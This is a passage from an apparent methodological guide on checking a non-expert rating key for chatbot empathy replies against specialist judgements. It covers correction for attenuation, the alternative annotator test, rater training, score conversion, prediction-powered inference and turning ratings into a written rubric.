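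An uncorrected 0.70 would be fairly ordinary for a model judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that correlations between judges and experts in 13 studies ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

The corrected 0.83 estimates how well the average of an unlimited number of non-experts would correlate with the average of an unlimited number of specialists. To estimate how well the team's actual key tracks the specialists' standard, the team should correct only for the panel's unreliability, which gives 0.70/√0.84, or 0.76. Neither correction removes errors that the non-experts share, so a corrected correlation well below 1 suggests that the two groups really do judge differently.

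The formula also makes assumptions that can fail. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) lists three: the random errors average to zero for each item, the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, and no source of error shifts every item at once. If the specialists saw the key before scoring, for example, their errors would resemble the key's, and the corrected correlation would be too high.

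The corrected correlation will also be too high if the team underestimates either reliability. If the panel's true reliability is 0.84 but a small sample gives an estimate of 0.40, the formula turns a correlation of 0.70 into 1.20, which is impossible. When Li and Ni correlated two measures of how difficult images were for a neural network, each averaged over only two training runs, the corrected correlation was beyond ±1 in 70 of 100 image classes. To avoid this, they correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller.

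Corrected values below 1 can be just as wrong, and the error is harder to notice. For example, the correction from 0.72 to 0.95 on the supervisors' test depended on a reliability of only about 0.6 for the experts' key. If that reliability had really been 0.75, the corrected correlation would have been 0.83. A modest error in one reliability estimate could therefore make a key with noticeable faults look nearly perfect.

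Disagreement between experts can also make a key look better, because the formula treats all of it as random error, even when the experts hold different standards. The more they disagree, the lower their reliability and the larger the correction. The team should report the uncorrected correlation first, with both reliabilities beside it, and shouldn't use a corrected figure to meet its requirement.

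### How many replies the specialists should score

The table shows how precisely a simple random sample would measure three of the statistics. Each entry is a 95% interval, and the third column again assumes a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

| Replies | Correlation of 0.70 | Mean difference | Agreement of 80% at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 | ±0.29 points | ±14 percentage points |
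| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | ±0.22 points | ±11 percentage points |
| 80 | 0.57 to 0.80 | ±0.18 points | ±9 percentage points |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 | ±0.11 points | ±6 percentage points |

With 50 replies, the interval around 0.70 runs from 0.52 to 0.82. Corrected for unreliability, it runs from 0.62 to 0.97, so the team could hardly distinguish a mediocre panel from an excellent one. The true interval is wider still, because this calculation treats both reliabilities as known exactly. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives a cautious method for small samples that accounts for this uncertainty. The correction is also only approximate for rank correlations (*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, 2026).

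A check of this size can expose a bad key but can't prove a key is good. If the team needs agreement of at least 85% at the pass mark and observes 60%, it can reject the key with confidence. If it observes 88%, there is still a substantial chance that the true figure is below 85%.

The team needs fewer specialist ratings if it only wants to know how a chatbot's replies would score on average. It can estimate the key's average error from the replies that both groups scored and subtract it from the key's average for all replies. Kim and Arawjo both give formulas for the number of specialist-scored replies that would be equally informative without the key. In simplified form,

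equivalent number = *n* ÷ (1 − *r*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

where *n* is the number of replies that specialists scored, *N* is the total number of replies and *r* is the correlation between the key and the specialists. With 50 specialist-scored replies out of 5,000 and a correlation of 0.70, the result is about 97, so the key nearly doubles the value of the specialists' work. With a correlation of 0.40 it is only 59.

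Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-scored items for each system and an *r*² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63). Arawjo advises against using the substitute at all if *r*² is below 0.2.

### The alternative annotator test

A correlation doesn't tell the team whether it can use the key in place of a specialist. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes or no answer for model judges that might replace human annotators, meaning people who label or rate items. With a non-expert key in place of the model judge, the test would work like this:

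1. Set one specialist aside.
2. For each reply, see whether the key or that specialist comes closer to the other specialists' scores. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of replies on which the key did at least as well, and the share on which the specialist did.
4. Test whether the key's share is significantly greater than the specialist's share minus an allowance for cost.
5. Repeat this for each specialist, with a correction for running several tests. The key passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

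Suppose three specialists score a reply 2, 3 and 4, and its score in the key is 3.2. When the team sets aside the 2, the other two scores average 3.5, and the key is closer to that average than the 2 is. The key is also closer when the team sets aside the 4, because the other two scores average 2.5. When the team sets aside the 3, the other two average exactly 3, so that specialist is closer than the key.

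Calderon and colleagues include the allowance because a model judge is much cheaper than a person. They suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. An allowance of 0.2 is generous. With 80 replies and no ties, a key would pass if it came closer than each of three specialists on 41 of them. With thousands of replies, it could pass by coming closer on just over 40%. A panel of 30 people costs far more than a model judge, so the empathy team should probably use 0.1, which raises the requirement from 41 replies to 45.

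Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. A key that scores every reply higher or lower than the experts do by the same amount can fail even if it ranks the replies perfectly. A team that only needs a ranking can first convert everyone's scores to ranks, as Calderon and colleagues suggest.

A more serious weakness is that the test favors scores near the middle of the specialists' opinions. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible substitute is the average of the humans' scores. When specialists disagree a lot, even a key that gives every reply the same score may be closer to that average than a specialist is. Suppose only a fifth of the variation in specialists' scores reflects real differences between replies, as with the psychiatrists' empathy ratings, and the rest is random error following a bell curve. A key that gave every reply the overall average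 would then beat each specialist on about 62% of replies and pass easily, even though it contained no information about which replies were better.

Something similar happened when Calderon and colleagues tested model judges on the summaries from *SummEval*. Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts', but it had the best average result of the six judges on the test's measure of closeness. The experts had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral was the only judge that also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare scores and reporting how well the humans agree. The team should also report the correlation.

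The test also requires each annotator to rate a good number of items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each compared only 10 pairs, too few to test the model judge against any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version for such cases. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the substitute's rating, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The substitute passes if the test can rule out a rise of more than 10% in disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha. For example, if the specialists have an alpha of 0.60, it may fall no lower than 0.56.

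This version would suit the empathy team if it recruited a dozen specialists who each had time for only a few replies. About 100 items are often enough. In simulations, random ratings never passed when the humans' alpha was above 0.1, but some passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Both tests still use the other specialists' ratings as the standard, so a pass supports using the key in place of one more specialist. It doesn't show that the key could replace the whole panel.

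### When experts disagree or don't exist

If the specialists split into groups that disagree, as the psychiatrists did over boundaries, the team should compare the key with each group separately. Omar and colleagues recommend this because, in their simulations, a substitute that followed the larger group usually passed even though it ignored the smaller one. Each group then needs at least three ratings per reply, which the team's three specialists can't provide.

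If only one specialist is available, there is no expert ceiling. Calderon and colleagues suggest checking whether a model judge or individual non-experts come closer to that specialist's scores. The team could choose between a model judge and its own non-expert key the same way, but it would have to trust one person's standard completely.

Comparing two separate sets of human ratings can also help. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out that a low correlation with one set is less of a concern if different sets also correlate poorly with each other. In that case, the quality may be badly defined, or people may disagree about it.

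The team can test without experts whether the key gives different scores to replies that should differ. It might compare replies from trained helpline volunteers with replies from untrained people. With 26 replies in each group, the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. But the volunteers' replies may be longer, so a key that merely favored longer replies could pass.

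Edited pairs avoid this problem. The team takes a reply, replaces one sentence with a dismissive sentence of the same length, and checks whether the edited version scores lower on the key. It can also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as changing the user's name, and check that the score stays about the same. Each rater should see only one version, or they will guess what the team is testing. These checks show only whether the key can detect faults that the team already knows how to create.

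The key should also predict something outside the ratings, such as whether users feel less distressed a week later. Correlations with such outcomes are usually small, as was the one between the soldiers' driving-test scores and crashes. The team would need about 190 users for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.10.

Even a clear correlation could be misleading, because people in worse trouble may receive more cautious replies and also feel worse a week later, whatever the replies are like. To separate the effect of the reply from that of the person's situation, the team could prepare two safe replies to each message, one with a higher score on the key, and randomly choose which to send. If users who received the higher-scoring replies did no better, the key would be a poor guide to what helps them, even if every specialist agreed with it.

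## Adjusting non-expert scores to the expert scale

If the check shows that scores from the key rank replies well but are too high and too close together, the empathy team may still be able to bring them into line with the specialists' scores. "Calibration" can mean either of two ways to do this. Medical educators usually mean training, in which examiners practise on performances that experts have already scored. Statisticians usually mean conversion, in which raters work as before and a formula is applied to their scores afterwards.

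Converting scores takes little effort and works on ratings the team already has, but it can't help raters notice a dismissive remark, whereas training might. A team that plans to do both should train its raters first, because training changes the scores that the formula has to convert.

### How far training closes the gap

In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains each criterion and what weak and strong performances look like. The raters then score examples, and the trainer tells them which scores were right and why. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the available studies and found that this training makes ratings more accurate. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects whether raters put people in the right order on each criterion. This is encouraging because conversion is worst at correcting the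 order.

Individual trials have had more mixed results. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (2023), Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues had 36 physical therapists score videos of a student testing a patient's hip muscle. A randomly chosen group attended two 90-minute online sessions, while the rest studied the scoring chart on their own. The table shows the therapists' agreement with the correct scores (weighted kappa). "Low starters" are the 25 therapists whose kappa was below 0.60 at the start.

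| | Before | After | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, everyone | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Self-study, everyone | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained, low starters | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Self-study, low starters | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The self-study group also improved at first, so practice or familiarity with the chart probably explains part of the trained group's gain. The difference between the two groups' progress was not statistically significant across all 36 people, but it was significant among those who started low. The 11 people who began above 0.60 gained nothing from training. A team with little time for training should therefore focus on the raters furthest from the experts.

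In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training and found no significant benefit. In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies, some of which found modest improvements while others found little change or stricter examiners. Stricter scoring could help a lay panel that is too generous. Where training helped, the benefit was clearest for borderline performances, which matter most to a team with a pass mark.

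Brief training can work well if the team also selects its raters for accuracy. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, Attali (2016) had 48 crowdworkers spend about half an hour scoring 20 essays from 1 to 6, and told them the correct score after each one. Eighteen passed an accuracy threshold, and 14 of them scored 100 more essays. Their scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the reference scores, compared with 0.88 for experienced raters, whose scores had helped set the reference. If the new raters shared no errors, the average of three of their scores would correlate at about 0.90 with the reference.

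Nobody tested the crowdworkers before training, so we can't tell how much the 14 had learned and how much they already knew. The same doubt applies to *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, a 2024 paper on rating explanations, because it compared two different groups of people. Crowdworkers agreed very little with each other (alpha of 0.139), while research assistants who had trained on graded examples and passed a test reached 0.721. The research assistants may also have agreed with each other without agreeing with experts.

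Badawi and colleagues had seven clinical trainees score chatbot replies, attend a workshop about their disagreements, and then score a new set. Six came closer to the experts' scores, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh got worse and left the panel. The study had no untrained group for comparison. Onboarding and workshops took only 15 of the project's 218 hours of human work.

Even careful training may leave a large gap between crowdworkers and experts on empathy. The crowdworkers in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), which introduced the EPITOME framework, worked through ten examples with automatic feedback, discussed the instructions in an hour-long call, and completed 20 tasks that the researchers checked by hand. The researchers dropped two people at that stage and spot-checked the others' later work. These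 crowdworkers still agreed with Kumar and colleagues' experts much less than the experts agreed with each other.

### Showing raters the right examples

General examples may not help a rater score a particular reply. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) tried choosing new examples for each item. Crowdworkers highlighted the phrases in medical abstracts that named a trial's participants, interventions or outcomes. Beside each sentence, a program displayed the three most similar sentences that experts had already labelled. The average worker's agreement with experts was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers in an earlier study who had only general examples.

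The table compares agreement with experts (Cohen's kappa) for the combined labels of three workers who had similar examples and those of about 11 workers who didn't.

| | Three workers with similar examples, majority vote | About 11 workers without them, majority vote | The same 11, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Interventions | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.68 |

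With a majority vote, good examples helped far more than extra raters on the two harder tasks. With Dawid-Skene, which gives more weight to workers who seem competent, the larger group closed most of the gap with the smaller group that saw good examples for outcomes, and did better than it for participants. The workers came from two different studies, so the examples may not explain all of the difference. Highlighting a phrase is also more concrete than judging empathy.

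The empathy team could do the same by showing raters three specialist-scored replies similar to the one they are rating. It would need to exclude those replies from its later check. Raters might also copy the score of the most similar example without understanding the reason for it, so the team should test them on some replies without examples.

Examples may provide much of the benefit of training even without formal instruction. In a study of language tests by Davis (2014), experienced teachers who had not yet received any training or seen the rubric were about as consistent as working examiners. Davis suggests that the example responses the teachers had received may have been enough to make them consistent. Training still brought their scores closer to the reference scores.

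Strict training can also make raters agree on something that nobody cares about. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers defined television violence so rigidly that their raters agreed closely, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Raters who learned to award an empathy point for every "I'm sorry to hear that" could also agree closely while misjudging empathy.

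### Converting scores with a straight line

The simplest conversion, linear linking, gives the non-experts' scores the same mean and spread as the experts'. The team calculates both from replies that both groups have rated:

converted score = expert mean + (expert SD ÷ non-expert SD) × (non-expert score − non-expert mean)

Suppose the panel's scores have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5, while the specialists' have a mean of 3.0 and an SD of 1.0. A panel score of 4.5 is one SD above the panel's mean, so it becomes 4.0, which is one SD above the specialists' mean.

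Regression uses the same formula but multiplies the last term by the correlation between the two groups' scores. If the correlation is 0.70, the 4.5 becomes 3.7. Regression pulls scores towards the mean because an unusually high panel score is often partly due to error. It gives the smallest average squared error of any straight line.

Regression is better for predicting the score specialists would give a particular reply. But its predictions vary less than real specialist scores, so a team that used them to count the replies below a low pass mark would find too few. Linear linking is usually better for that count.

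### What conversion does to the cadets' scores

The weakest quarter of the cadets on the military leadership test, whose average ratings covered a narrow range, illustrate what conversion can achieve and what it costs. Legree and colleagues fitted this line to them:

cadets' average = 0.30 × experts' average + 3.98

They also plotted a line for the best quarter, with a slope of 0.94 and a constant of 0.55, although their text gives the slope as 1.00. The two lines imply these equivalents:

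| Experts' average | Weakest quarter's average | Best quarter's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.58 | 2.43 |
| 7 | 6.08 | 7.13 |
| 9 | 6.68 | 9.01 |

If the experts' pass mark is 7, applying it directly to the weakest cadets' averages would reject even a typical response that experts rate 9. The equivalent pass mark on these cadets' scale is 6.08.

To convert in the other direction, we subtract 3.98 from the cadets' average and divide by 0.30. The division magnifies any error in the average, so an error of 0.2 points becomes about 0.67. An error of that size is realistic, since the average of the 89 or so cadets in this quarter would have a standard error of 0.2 if their individual ratings of a response had an SD of 1.9. With only 30 of these cadets, the standard error would be 0.35 before conversion and nearly 1.2 afterwards.

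For the best quarter, an error of 0.2 becomes only 0.21. Conversion can therefore restore a compressed range but not the lost precision. If individual ratings were equally scattered in both groups, a panel of weak cadets would need about ten times as many people for its converted scores to be as precise.

Legree and colleagues' line predicts the cadets' average from the experts', but a team with a non-expert key needs to predict the experts' average from the non-experts'. Inverting the line exaggerates the differences between responses, because the line accounts for only 71% of the variation in the cadets' averages. The table compares the results of three conversions, assuming that the experts' ratings average 5 across all responses.

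| Cadets' average | Legree's line turned round | Linear linking | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.58 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 6.08 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 6.68 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.8 |

A response that these cadets rate 6.08 would therefore get about 6.4 from the experts on average, not 7. To accept only responses with a predicted expert score of at least 7, a team should set the cadets' pass mark at about 6.3.

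### Curves, and a separate function for each criterion

A straight line won't fit well if the panel distinguishes bad replies clearly but gives all decent ones nearly the same score. Monotone regression allows a curve of any shape, as long as it never falls. The team sorts the shared replies by the panel's score and lists the specialists' scores in that order, for example 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The fourth score is lower than the third, so the team replaces both with their average, which gives 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5. It repeats this until no score is lower than the one before. The team then uses a new reply's panel score to find its place in the list, and gives it the adjusted score there or a value between the two neighboring scores.

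A rank correlation higher than the ordinary correlation can suggest that a curve is worth trying. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a model judge and three doctoral students in health informatics scored replies to people with mistaken beliefs about health. The ordinary correlation between the judge's scores and the students' average was 0.57, while the rank correlation was 0.72. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a curved relationship could explain the gap, but so could a few extreme scores.

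Monotone regression is also more sensitive to odd scores because it can bend. With 30 shared replies, two odd specialist scores near the top can change the converted score of every excellent reply, and the pooling creates ties among converted scores. A straight line is safer unless a curve clearly does better on replies that the team didn't use to fit it.

Each criterion needs its own function, because a panel can be generous about one quality and harsh about another. Suppose it scores warmth one point too high and respect correctly. Subtracting half a point from both scores would leave each wrong by half a point. Separate functions don't require more replies, since the specialists can score each reply on every criterion.

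Some adjustments will still be less trustworthy than others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, agreement between two experts was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. A line fitted to scores with low agreement will be less certain if the disagreement is random error. If the experts hold different standards, there may be no single expert scale to convert to.

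The empathy team can make better use of its 80 replies through cross-validation than by fitting its functions on the 30 it set aside for decisions and testing them on the other 50. With 30 replies and a correlation of 0.70, the slope of a regression line has a standard error of about 19% of its value. To cross-validate, the team divides all 80 replies into five groups of 16, fits the function on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. It should compare the average error with and without conversion. If conversion reduces the error, the team can fit the final function on all 80 replies. Otherwise, it should use the scores unconverted.

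### Correcting an average with a few expert scores

Often the team only wants to know how good a chatbot's replies are on average. It can then skip the conversion of individual scores and correct the average directly, as in the previous section. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method in *Science* in 2023 as prediction-powered inference:

estimate = non-expert mean on all replies + mean of (expert score − non-expert score) on the subset

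Suppose the panel's average for 1,000 replies is 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Specialists also score 60 of the replies, chosen at random, and their scores average 0.9 points lower than the panel's for the same 60. The estimated specialist average for all 1,000 replies is then 5.6 − 0.9 = 4.7.

The method doesn't require the panel to be accurate, or even its errors to follow a line, but the subset must be random. If the team sent its specialists only the replies that looked suspicious, the 0.9 would apply to suspicious replies and not to the other 940. The sample can include extra close cases if the team weights the differences accordingly.

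The estimate's variance is

variance = *D* × (1/*n* − 1/*N*) + *E*/*N*

where *n* is the number of replies that specialists scored, *N* is the total number, *D* is the variance of the differences between the two groups' scores, and *E* is the variance of the specialists' scores. The average of the *n* specialist scores alone has a variance of *E*/*n*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the panel's ratings help exactly when *D* is smaller than *E*. In other words, the gap between the groups has to vary less from reply to reply than the specialists' scores do. The size of the average gap doesn't matter.

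If both groups' scores have the same spread, *D* is smaller than *E* when the scores have a correlation above 0.5. Suppose both sets of scores have an SD of 1.5 and their correlation is 0.80. The standard error of the estimate is then 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the 60 specialist scores alone, so the 95% interval narrows from 4.7 ± 0.38 to 4.7 ± 0.25. Without the panel, the team would need about 138 specialist scores to get the same precision.

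When the correlation is weaker, adding the panel's ratings at full weight can make the estimate worse. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the panel's scores by a weight. The best weight is approximately the slope of the regression that predicts specialists' scores from the panel's. The table shows how many specialist scores the 60 would be equivalent to with each version.

| Correlation | Full weight | Best weight |
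|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 138 | 151 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 78 |
| 0.30 | 44 | 66 |

The last column follows from the formula by Kim and Arawjo in the previous section, which assumes the best weight. The team has to estimate that weight from its 60 replies, so the real benefit will be slightly smaller.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems mainly use the method with a model judge instead of a panel. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), model judges tend to avoid extreme categories, much as the weakest cadets did. The paper contrasts prediction-powered inference with methods that model how often the judge mistakes one category for another. Prediction-powered inference doesn't model these mistakes, so it avoids the errors that come from modeling them incorrectly.

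*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two product versions. People label individual documents, but the goal is to measure the share of good documents among the top results for each query. The ordinary method can't combine labels at one level with a measure at another, so the researchers reformulated it. The empathy team would have a similar problem if its specialists scored single replies but it wanted to evaluate whole conversations.

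None of this improves the score of any particular reply. The panel might give two replies a 6 when the specialists would give one a 6 and the other a 3. Subtracting 0.9 gives both a 5.1. The average across all 1,000 replies would still be about right, but the team couldn't use the corrected scores to decide which of the two to show a user.

Comparing chatbots requires a separate correction for each one. Morabito and colleagues compared their model judge with human raters from their own lab. The judge's scores averaged 3.85 for work produced with GPT models and 3.56 for work produced with Claude models, a GPT lead of 0.29 points. The human averages were 3.52 and 3.40, a lead of 0.12. Applying the same correction to both sets of judge scores would leave the lead at 0.29, while separate corrections would reduce it to 0.12. The corrections come from small samples, so the difference between them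 is uncertain.

### What conversion can't repair

Since conversion keeps replies in the panel's order, it can't move an overrated reply full of stock phrases below a better one. If the team can measure what misled the panel, it can correct for that by, say, predicting the specialists' score from both the panel's score and the number of stock phrases. Two replies with the same panel score could then get different converted scores, and some pairs would switch order. With 80 shared replies, the team can try only one or two such features before it starts fitting noise. It also can't correct for a feature it hasn't thought of or can't easily measure, such as subtle condescension.

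Merged criteria are harder to repair. Suppose a halo effect leads the panel to give each of two replies a 4 for both warmth and respect, but the specialists give one of them a 2 for respect. The two replies have identical panel scores, so any adjustment based on those scores alone will give them the same result. The team would have to collect new ratings, perhaps from different people for each criterion, or ask its specialists to score respect.

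Conversion also can't settle whose standard to use when experts and lay people want different things from a reply.

### When to fit the function again

A conversion function describes how one panel scored one kind of reply. It can become wrong if the panel or the kind of reply changes, or if the experts change their minds.

A new version of the chatbot will probably be the most common reason that a formula for adjusting non-expert scores stops working. Suppose the non-expert panel overrated the old version by a point because panelists liked its stock phrases, and the team's formula subtracts that point. If the new version uses hardly any stock phrases, the panel may score it correctly, and the formula will make it look a point worse than it is. The team might then reject a real improvement.

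Replies from a better chatbot can also score beyond the range the team has tested. If only five of the 80 shared replies scored above 4 and most of the new replies do, the upper end of the function is based on just five specialist judgements. A steep line can even produce impossible scores. For example, inverting Legree's line for the weakest cadets would convert an average of 7.2 into 10.7.

The team should also refit the function after it recruits a different kind of rater, retrains the panel or rewords a question. Gradual changes, such as raters becoming more lenient over months, are easier to miss because no one decides to make them.

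A small routine check would catch the larger problems. With each new version, the specialists score 20 random replies, and the team compares their scores with the converted ones. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting an average error of half a point. The panel also rescores 20 old replies, mixed in with the new ones. If its scores for the old replies have risen, the raters have changed. If they haven't, but the converted scores for the new replies are wrong, the more likely causes are the new replies' style and a change in the specialists' standard. The specialists can rescore a few old replies to find out which.

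## Turning ratings into a written rubric

The empathy team needs a rubric to score replies that aren't in its key. To write one, the team has to work out why one old reply earned a 2 and another a 1, write down the reasons, and check that someone who hasn't seen the key can use them to reach the same scores.

### Choosing the criteria

A criterion is useful only if raters can tell it apart from the others. Suppose the panel's average ratings for warmth and understanding correlate at 0.80, and each set of averages has a reliability of 0.85. Without random error, the correlation would be 0.80/0.85, or 0.94, so the panel is rating nearly the same thing twice. If the specialists' scores on the two criteria are just as closely related, the team can merge them. If the specialists separate them easily, the panel probably has a halo effect, and the team needs new ratings.

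Ratings also can't reveal a criterion that none of the rated replies meets. If the chatbot never asks users questions, its replies won't differ in how well they draw people out, so no analysis of the ratings will show that this matters.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay people who had used such services, and five language models. They wrote criteria for answers to nutrition or algebra prompts after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three outputs.

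For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted a list of every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. One model's criterion called for a detailed assessment of the added sugar but set no threshold. In general, experts relied on professional standards, lay users emphasised plain language and layout, and models mostly restated the prompt.

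Before the dietitians saw any outputs, they wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions. The lay users and the models wrote none. After reading the outputs, the lay users averaged 0.4 and the models still had none. The dietitians wrote no criteria about formatting until they read the outputs, when they added an average of 1.4.

People often added criteria to correct faults in the outputs, while models tended to build criteria from whatever the outputs contained. For example, one model added a criterion that rewarded outputs for explaining how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian added one against using the term at all.

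Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend working in stages:

1. Experts write criteria before they see any outputs.
2. Models, also without seeing outputs, check that the criteria cover everything in the prompt and help to turn vague wishes into checkable statements.
3. Lay users add criteria while they try out the product.
4. If the budget allows, experts return to look carefully for errors and omissions in the outputs.

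Nobody has tested this workflow in practice, and the study didn't measure whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable scores. The models were from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so current ones might write better criteria. But the empathy team loses little by asking its specialists for criteria before showing them any replies or ratings.

### From scored replies to three levels

Suppose one of the specialists' criteria, scored from 0 to 2, is how well a reply encourages a person to say more. A user has written that they moved to a new city in March and still eat lunch alone in their car. The table shows five invented replies.

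| Reply | Panel's average | Specialists' scores |
|---|---|---|
| A. "That sounds hard. You're stronger than you think." | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B. "Do you want to talk about it?" | 1.0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C. "Have you thought about joining a gym?" | 1.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D. "I'm here if you need anything." | 1.0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| E. "What are those lunches like for you?" | 1.8 | 2, 2, 2 |

The team first looks for anchors, which are example outputs that illustrate a level. An anchor's average rating should be stable, and the specialists should agree with it. If 30 people rate each output and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average has a standard error of 0.11, which is small enough to separate the levels.

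A stable average isn't enough, though. Suppose nearly everyone gave B a 1, while half the panel gave D a 0 and the other half gave it a 2. Both replies average 1.0, but the panel disagreed about D rather than finding it middling. A, B and E are good anchors. The team should find two or three anchors for each level, with different lengths and tones, so that graders don't learn to reward length.

Reply C can't anchor the panel's score, because the panel and the specialists disagree about it. But it may be the most useful reply in the table, because it shows a mistake that the written description has to prevent. The panel apparently gave credit for the question mark, while the specialists saw advice phrased as a question.

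To describe the levels, the team compares anchors on either side of each boundary. A gives the user nothing to answer, while B invites them to talk. B would suit almost anyone with a problem, while E picks up something that this user said. A first draft might be:

| Score | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reply doesn't invite the person to describe their situation or feelings. Advice phrased as a question scores 0. | A, C |
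| 1 | The reply invites the person to say more, but the invitation would fit almost any message. | B |
| 2 | The reply invites the person to say more about something particular that they mentioned. | E |

A grader can now choose a level by asking whether the reply invites the person to say more and, if so, whether the same invitation would suit somebody with a different problem. If the levels were "little", "some" and "much" encouragement, graders would have to decide for themselves where the boundaries are.

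Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) say in *iRULER* that non-experts often write ambiguous criteria and poorly separated levels. Their writing tool explains why a text earned its level and why it didn't earn a higher one. The team writing the rubric can include the same two explanations for each anchor. The tool also scores draft rubrics against a "rubric-of-rubrics". In an experiment with 36 people, those who used it improved their rubrics more than those who got simpler feedback, though a language model did the scoring.

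Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to test one thing and to include all the information needed to apply it. Criteria also couldn't overlap, so that a model didn't lose points twice for the same fault. Writers chose a severity label, such as "critically important", before they chose a numerical weight, which helped keep the weights consistent. When independent experts checked whether the finished criteria were valid, agreement was 93.9%. This suggests the criteria were sensible, but reviewers can easily miss criteria that were left out.

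### Testing and revising the draft

The team should test the draft on new raters and new replies. For example, the specialists and 20 new raters could score the same 40 new replies. Half of the new raters would get the whole rubric and half would get only the anchors. If both halves match the specialists equally well, the written descriptions probably add little.

The team can find what to revise by counting the disagreements at each boundary between scores. Suppose raters using the rubric give a 0 to 90% of the replies the specialists rated 0, but give a 1 to 40% of the replies the specialists rated 2. Many of the replies in that 40% resemble "Was it easier before you moved?", which mentions a detail but allows a one-word answer. If the specialists still think such replies deserve a 2, the team adds a sentence about them and a new anchor to the rubric.

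It then has to test the revised rubric on another batch and correct the ratings of similar replies in the key. The original panel may have given those replies a 1, which would make a grader who followed the new rubric seem wrong.

Some problems require more than rewording a level. A reply with five questions about the user's lunches meets the description of a 2 but reads like an interrogation, so the team may need a separate criterion for pressure. The rubric also needs a rule for when the criterion doesn't apply, because if a user says they would rather not talk, the best reply may score 0.

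Szymanski and colleagues also noticed that participants sometimes left a criterion broad on purpose, to mark a point that people should discuss. That can work for specialists who meet regularly, but it's riskier with a model judge, which will return a score even if the criterion is unclear.

### Extracting criteria automatically

Language models can suggest criteria from existing ratings or preferences. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) starts with pairs of outputs in which people have chosen the better one. A model proposes criteria to explain each choice, checks whether a judge applying them makes the same choice, and refines them if not. The method then condenses the criteria into a small set. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar check on text and images, and revises or discards rubrics that fail it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns from experts' inline comments on documents. Each of its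 criteria includes example quotes and boundaries that separate it from similar criteria, much like the rule about advice phrased as a question.

But reproducing a preference is a weak test of a criterion. "The reply is longer" might explain many of the panel's choices without being a good reason for any of them. A criterion can also fit the pair it was written for too closely to be useful elsewhere. *PReMISE* (2026), which audits rubrics from different sources, found that Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only 3% of prompts.

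If most of the panel overrates stock phrases, an automatic method may well turn that shared error into a criterion. But a specialist can read that criterion and delete it, whereas the same error is much harder to spot in a column of average scores.

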